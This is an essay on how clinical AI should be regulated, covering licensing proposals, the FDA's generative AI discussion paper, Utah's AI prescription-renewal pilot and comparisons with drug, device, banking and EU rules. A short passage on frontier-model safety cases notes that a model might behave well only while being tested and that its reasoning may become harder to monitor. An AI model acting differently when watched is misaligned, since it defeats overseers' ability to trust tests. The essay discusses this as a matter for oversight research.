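Someone has to decide what a developer must show before patients depend on its model, whatever a statute calls that model. Three groups of American writers want to settle this by licensing clinical AI. Patel and Blumenthal's scheme is the least detailed, and includes certification examinations and possibly a national review board. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues (2025) proposed licensing software much as states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under a doctor's supervision. At the time, Congress was considering a bill that would let AI prescribe drugs without a human signature. In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) focus mainly on software that makes decisions about patients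 without a clinician reviewing each case.

### How a model would get a licence and lose it

Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. Before a model could see patients there, it would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which American doctors take on the way to independent practice, and on any relevant specialty examinations. Patel and Blumenthal would also use examinations written for people. Bressman and colleagues would require the model to pass "AI national board examinations" in competences that the licensing body had set in advance.

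The model would then work under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does. Bergman and colleagues propose that clinicians review its cases in the clinic until it has handled a set number of patients. Bressman and colleagues prefer nationally accredited "implementation centers", whose staff would presumably get good at spotting a model's mistakes. But patients at a large teaching hospital may differ from those in a rural clinic. Rariy, the FDA adviser, told Craven that developers should also validate generative AI in community clinics and in patients' homes.

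A model that passed would get a licence for certain work only. In Bergman's example, it could take histories and recommend next steps, but it couldn't prescribe without a clinician. Under Bressman and colleagues' proposal, the licence would specify the model's functions, its patients and how independently it could act. These limits deal with much of the difficulty of testing software that accepts any question, but they do so by making the licence more like a device's intended use.

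Each hospital would also decide what the model may do, just as it decides which operations a licensed surgeon may perform. Bergman justifies this step with the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its supplier had reported good results, but when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients in 2021, it missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

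The licence Bergman and colleagues propose would expire after a year or two. Bressman and colleagues would require annual retesting on updated tests and reports on patient outcomes. In the table that Penn LDI reproduces from their article, a board could put a model on probation, order changes to it or withdraw its licence, and a public database would list disciplined models.

Bressman and colleagues would assign liability for errors according to how freely the model acted. The supervising clinician and her institution would be liable under restricted licences and for higher-risk functions, while developers would become liable as the model gained autonomy in lower-risk work. The clinician could therefore become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the most dangerous errors even if she had little control over them. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* proposes a better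 test, which bases liability on whether human review is meaningful or merely formal.

None of these steps requires anyone to know how the model reaches its answers.

The proposals differ most over who would be in charge. Bressman and colleagues would ideally create a federal digital licensing board, but keep the FDA's assessment before release and let state medical boards handle discipline. Bergman and colleagues want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certificates would bind the states. Some campaigners would rather leave licensing to the states. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill from a group of mostly conservative state legislators, would recognise autonomous AI as a new class of healthcare provider. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) adds that regulations must not protect the economic interests of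 human "incumbents". Licensing thus appeals to people who think clinical AI has too little oversight and to people who think doctors are too protected from competition.

### Examinations and practitioners that change

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye responded to Bressman and colleagues' article in an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They call the idea a "clever thought experiment" and like its flexibility, but expect that some central regulator would still have to assess each model's potential for harm before release. They also doubt that medical boards, which know how to judge doctors, could develop the expertise to judge AI, and they think the proposal leaves open who would answer for AI's errors.

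Examinations are another weak point. Examiners know much less about how models go wrong than about how people do, so the same pass is weaker evidence of a model's competence. The median human score is also a low bar by now. GPT-4 beat the USMLE pass mark by more than 20 percentage points on practice questions in 2023, so the examination would do little to separate a good clinical model from a poor one in 2026. (Since 2022 candidates have received only a pass or a fail on the first of its three steps, so somebody would also have to work out what the median is.)

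The FDA's discussion paper keeps the idea of an examination but changes what is tested. According to Innolitics, the agency recognises that a public test may have been in a model's training data, may have become too easy, or may not represent the relevant patients. It lists ten things to test instead. One is whether a model gives consistent answers when testers repeat a question, paraphrase it or reorder the facts, which medical schools don't need to test in their students. Another is whether the model recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, without sending everybody to hospital to be safe.

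Testers would then check the model in conditions closer to real care. The least intrusive option is to run it on past patients' records. In "shadow deployment", it works alongside clinicians who don't see its output. Testers could also use actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or follow patients in a prospective study. Where a question has no single correct answer, the agency might compare the model with the consensus of a panel or with a median clinician. These standards are very different because a panel can catch its members' individual mistakes, which remain part of the median clinician's performance.

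In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) finds little here that is new. Device makers already have to verify that a product meets its specification and validate that it works for its users, and she thinks the FDA has mostly renamed these steps. She points out that pass marks should follow from a specification, yet the paper doesn't discuss how to write one for software whose outputs vary. This seems the more serious problem, because an examiner can't decide whether 94% is good enough until someone has said what the model is for and which mistakes patients could tolerate.

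Licensing also depends on the version in use being the one that was tested. Stanford Medicine (2025) notes that a generative model can change daily, so the tested version may no longer exist by the end of a traditional trial. If a developer updates a model every month and the board tests it once a year, eleven of the twelve versions go untested. The board could license only one version. Rerunning a written test on each new version would cost little, but repeating a residency with real patients would be expensive. The FDA is considering wider use of plans in which a manufacturer sets out future changes, and the tests they must pass, before making them.

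What the licence covers also matters. Dattani's *From Software to Practitioner* (2025) summarises a proposal by Bressman and colleagues in which the developer gets a core licence for the base model. The FDA would instead evaluate "the final user-facing device" (quoted in Eglovitch). The FDA's choice is more convincing because two hospitals can use the same base model with different instructions and drug databases, and only one hospital's database might be out of date.

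The FDA's most consequential question is whether to let products onto the market with less certainty about their benefits and risks if their makers monitor them more closely afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before release measures one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Innolitics is paid to help companies get devices to market, so it has an interest in cheaper entry. Lenz recalls that the FDA has suggested similar trades for other devices but, in her experience, has been reluctant to make them.

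None of this is policy yet. Covington notes that the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices came out in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later. Lawyers disagree about whether the agency already has the power to do what it describes. The Mondaq article *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* predicts that Congress would almost certainly have to change the law. Lenz thinks the steps before release fit existing procedures and only the later monitoring might need new powers.

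### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone ahead with something like a supervised pilot. In January 2026 it announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah grants such waivers for one to three years.

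The system can renew only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the list of about 190 drugs leaves out painkillers, ADHD medicines and injections. A patient confirms that she is in Utah, and the software reads her prescription history and asks her clinical questions. If all seems well, it is meant eventually to send the renewal straight to a pharmacy, for a $4 fee. It passes doubtful cases to a doctor. Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance that holds the system to a doctor's standard.

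Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs, after which the software is to handle that class alone. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) instead describes the threshold as the first 250 patients, which would be little more than one patient for each of the 192 drugs. Even with 250 reviews per class, the rule of three implies that a class with no serious errors in those reviews could still have a true rate of 1.2%, or 120 serious errors per 10,000 renewals.

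In May, Utah published results for the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctors agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time. The AI escalated the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget. So out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and the doctors would disagree with about 65 of them, which would go to the pharmacy if the AI worked alone.

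That doesn't mean 65 patients would have been harmed. A doctor might disagree because she wants a blood test first or would renew for 30 days instead of 90. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and were judging a recommendation the AI had already made, which might both have made them more likely to agree. The state has started an independent review, which should be more informative. Doctronic had earlier told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those were urgent-care cases and the company reviewed them itself.

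Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed doctor was reviewing every refill in the first phase, which was still under way in August. This is a good answer for now, but the board is presumably also worried about the later phase, when doctors no longer review every refill. The American College of Physicians (2026) has also urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

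Some objections concern information the software lacks. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) notes that it can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. A *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examines whether the pilot should require access to health records from the patient's usual doctor, and compares this with the information American clinicians have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because a busy doctor may approve a renewal after a glance at the screen. But if missing records lead the AI and the reviewing doctor to make the same mistake, comparing their decisions won't reveal it.

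### Whether the supervising doctor helps

In Utah, as in the licensing proposals, a doctor's supervision is supposed to make the software safer. Emanuel, who co-wrote the licensing framework, has since questioned this. In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, he, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla asked whether autonomous AI will provide better care than doctors who use AI. They think it quite possibly will for some tasks, and that AI will probably be ready to do such work alone in "some, maybe many" settings by 2030.

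Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 doctors who reviewed 302 of them. It also describes a Microsoft system that diagnosed 56 difficult cases about four times as accurately as doctors did, although the doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a 2023 randomised trial it cites, patients who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

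The essay's most important evidence is a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, which found that pairing people with AI helped when the people were better at the task, but produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. The essay attributes the worse results partly to people's tendency to distrust software, which is strongest among experts, and partly to doctors losing skills they no longer practise.

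A little algebra shows how a competent doctor could make things worse. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and *f* the share of the AI's right answers that she changes to wrong ones. Her review improves accuracy only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a doctor reviewing an AI's answers corrects half of its errors and wrongly changes 2% of its right answers. If the AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, she corrects 50 errors and introduces 18, which reduces the total to 68. If a better AI is wrong in only 10 cases, she corrects 5 errors and introduces about 20, which raises the total to about 25. She is as good a doctor as before, but she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to get wrong.

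The inequality counts all errors equally, but some errors harm patients more than others. The 5 errors she corrects might be fatal doses, and the 20 she introduces might be slightly worse choices of skin cream. A hospital could also send her only the cases where the AI's confidence is low. Even if her corrections don't help, she may be worth keeping during a pilot, because her disagreements with the AI show the hospital where to look for problems.

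Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel* that Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about AI, objected that the studies weren't based on real-world medicine, so the claim "remains unproven". Emanuel accepts that few of the studies took place in real clinics. He blames the shortage on a lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment. There are also commercial interests, since Neal Khosla runs a virtual primary-care company and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

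The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors and so has an interest in the matter, published a framework for doctors' role in the same week. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Axios, 2026), AMA chief executive John Whyte said that doctors must stay involved because medicine means delivering care to people. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practicing medicine.

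Whyte's reply doesn't show that a doctor's review makes a diagnosis more accurate. A patient could want a person with her and still be better off if that person didn't change the AI's reading of her scan. The AMA's framework makes the stronger point that doctors weigh competing risks against each patient's circumstances and goals. Two patients with the same correct diagnosis may reasonably want different treatments, and none of the diagnostic contests measured how well the AI would help them choose.

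### What other regulators ask for

Regulators elsewhere have faced the same choice between testing results and asking how something works. The table compares what they ask for. The EU row covers only AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

| Regime | Evidence of performance | Understanding required | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Controlled trials in patients | Toxicity, behaviour in the body and manufacture, but not a known mechanism | Reports of side effects, and sometimes further studies |
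| FDA device clearance | Usually tests showing that the product is as safe and effective as one already on sale | The design and its known risks | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
| US exemption for decision support | None for the FDA before release | A clinician must be able to review the basis of each recommendation | No routine reporting to the FDA |
| US bank model-risk guidance | Comparison of predictions with outcomes | Whether the model's design and assumptions are sound | Continued checks, more thorough for riskier models |
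| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Accuracy figures in the instructions for use | Enough to interpret the output, know its limits and overrule it | A monitoring plan and reports of serious incidents |
| Safety case for a frontier model | Tests of dangerous abilities and of safeguards | An argument for why the tests show that the risk is acceptable | Mostly up to the developer, with some legal duties to report incidents |

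American drug law comes closest to London's position that results matter more than explanations. If nobody knows how a drug works, the manufacturer only has to disclose this on the label. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders said they would normally require one good trial with supporting evidence, rather than two trials. That evidence can include knowledge of how the drug works.

Understanding how a treatment works matters much more when a large trial is impossible. In 2025 doctors treated a baby called KJ Muldoon with a gene-editing therapy designed for his own mutation. The FDA has since described a pathway for such treatments that relies heavily on a plausible account of why they should work, which partly makes up for the small number of patients. Developers must still show that the therapy hit its target and that patients improved.

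Since 2016, American law has exempted some decision-support software entirely from device regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the later discussion paper draws on similar ideas without changing the exemption.

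A clinician doesn't need a faithful explanation to review a recommendation in this way. If a model recommends a lower dose and cites a kidney result and a guideline, she can check both, regardless of how the model reached its recommendation. But the exemption assumes that she will check them and recognise a bad reason. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians mostly did not benefit from explanations that revealed a biased model was relying on the wrong information. It is therefore risky to let the possibility of review replace all testing before release.

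Device clearance requires more, although Medical Economics notes that it doesn't necessarily require proof that patients do better. So far, it has been applied to generative AI only in limited ways. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses the technology in a regulated way, but Innolitics cites UpDoc, an insulin product the FDA cleared in December 2025. The two sources may be using different definitions, because UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol governs the treatment. Reviewers can read the protocol line by line, so the FDA can fully understand the part that could do the most harm.

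Banks have a longer history of checking opaque models. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, asked banks both to compare a model's predictions with what happened and to assess whether its theory and assumptions made sense. If a vendor wouldn't reveal its code, a bank could rely more on changing the inputs and comparing the results with those of other models. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced this with more flexible guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, although banks would find these models the hardest to assess.

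Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act require that people who use a high-risk system receive instructions describing its accuracy and foreseeable risks. Whoever supervises the system must understand its capacities and limits, be aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and be able to disregard its output or stop it. Supervisors need practical knowledge of when the system fails, but not a mechanistic understanding of it. The EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

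Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, so the *JAMA* essay doesn't necessarily show that the rule would make patients worse off. A hospital could arguably comply by monitoring the AI's error rate and giving a doctor the power to switch it off. The doctor would then supervise the system as a whole, and her distrust of individual answers would do less harm.

Safety cases come from industries such as nuclear power, where an operator has to argue, with evidence, that a plant is safe enough to run. Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to frontier AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer might argue that its model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. The first argument can rest mostly on tests, but the last needs more than that, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test.

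OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly the evidence for such an argument can weaken. A developer that relied on reading its model's chain of thought would have to find other evidence once the reasoning became harder to monitor. Understanding matters most for frontier models because nobody can learn an acceptable rate of catastrophes by counting them, but researchers can still interpret only a small part of what these models do. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to explain their models' internal workings.

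### When results are enough

These regimes don't follow a common theory, but they have some patterns in common. Regulators can rely on results when they can count failures before too many people are hurt, and they have more reason to ask how something works when failures are rare, hidden or permanent.

The more severe an error is, the lower its rate must be, and the more cases a tester needs. People can safely learn from mistakes in use only if the mistakes can be reversed. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can reconsider next week, but a doctor can't undo a bleed in the brain. Monitoring is useless until somebody finds out that an answer was wrong, so the speed of feedback also matters. Doses in the insulin trial could be adjusted every few days because blood sugar responds quickly, whereas a missed cancer may stay hidden for a year. If testers don't know what kind of failure to look for,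 more cases of the same kind won't help, as with the asthma patients.

The FDA's proposed grid has one axis for how independently the software acts and another for how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice about poison ivy ranks low, while advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though both are only information. Prescribing antibiotics without supervision for confirmed strep throat ranks below ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using both axes but recommends that the agency refine them.

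Neither axis measures how soon anyone would notice a mistake. That is a serious omission if the FDA wants to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards, because monitoring only helps with mistakes that someone notices.

### A renewal assistant and a diagnostician

Suppose a group of clinics wants to use one AI to renew prescriptions and another to diagnose new patients, both without a doctor checking each case. Each AI handles 200 people a day, and doctors review a random 5% of each AI's cases, or 10 a day.

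For renewals, this is a reasonable safeguard. The main dangers are well known, such as renewing a drug for someone whose kidneys have got worse or who has become pregnant. The doctors can usually judge a renewal from the record and a few extra questions, so they learn the same day whether it was right. After 300 days they will have reviewed 3,000 cases, and if they have found no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of such errors is below 1 in 1,000. A pharmacist may catch some of the remaining errors, and a 90-day limit means a person or a machine will review the prescription again within three months.

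Programmers can also write some of the safeguards in ordinary code. The software might block renewals of a certain drug unless the record contains a kidney test from the past year, whatever the language model recommends. Anyone can read and check that rule. The clinics then need to know very little about how the model works internally, because the worst harm it could do is narrow and the rule guards against it.

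The diagnostician is much harder to monitor. If 1 in 500 of its patients has a dangerous illness, such as an early cancer behind a persistent cough, and the AI misses a tenth of these illnesses, then 146 of the 73,000 patients it sees in a year are dangerously ill, and it sends about 15 of them home with false reassurance. The doctors' 5% sample contains 3,650 patients a year, about 7 of them dangerously ill, and on average includes fewer than one missed illness. Even if the sample includes such a case, the reviewer may also judge the cough harmless.

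The clinics would therefore learn almost nothing about the most important errors from random checks after release. A regulator should ask for more evidence before release, including a test on hundreds of known dangerous cases that differ in wording and in how obvious the illness is. If the AI caught all of 300 independent cases, the clinics could be fairly confident that it would miss fewer than 1 in 100 similar ones. They would still need a trial that followed patients for months after the AI sent them home, to find illnesses that nobody had thought to include in the test.

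Understanding would help most with that last group. If researchers could show that the AI was ignoring weight loss whenever the patient was young, testers would know which cases to add. Researchers can rarely show this for a large language model, and a regulator shouldn't accept a fluent explanation in its place. It could instead ask for what developers can provide, such as the exact version tested, permission to rerun cases with one detail changed, and readable rules that send anyone with certain symptoms to a doctor.

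In 2018, the FDA authorised a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the photographs. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* treats such programs as a precedent for autonomous medical AI. But that program checks for one disease with visible signs and refers patients with a positive result to a specialist, while an AI that accepts any medical complaint can fail in many more ways.

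Some schemes would treat the two AIs alike. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, puts autonomous diagnosis and autonomous prescribing in the same "red zone" of uses to avoid without formal evidence and governance. Grouping them makes sense for new prescriptions, because choosing a drug usually involves deciding what is wrong with the patient. It makes less sense for renewals, where a clinician has already made that decision. For the same reason, if Utah wanted Doctronic's AI to start new treatments, the AI's record on renewals would be weak evidence that it could.
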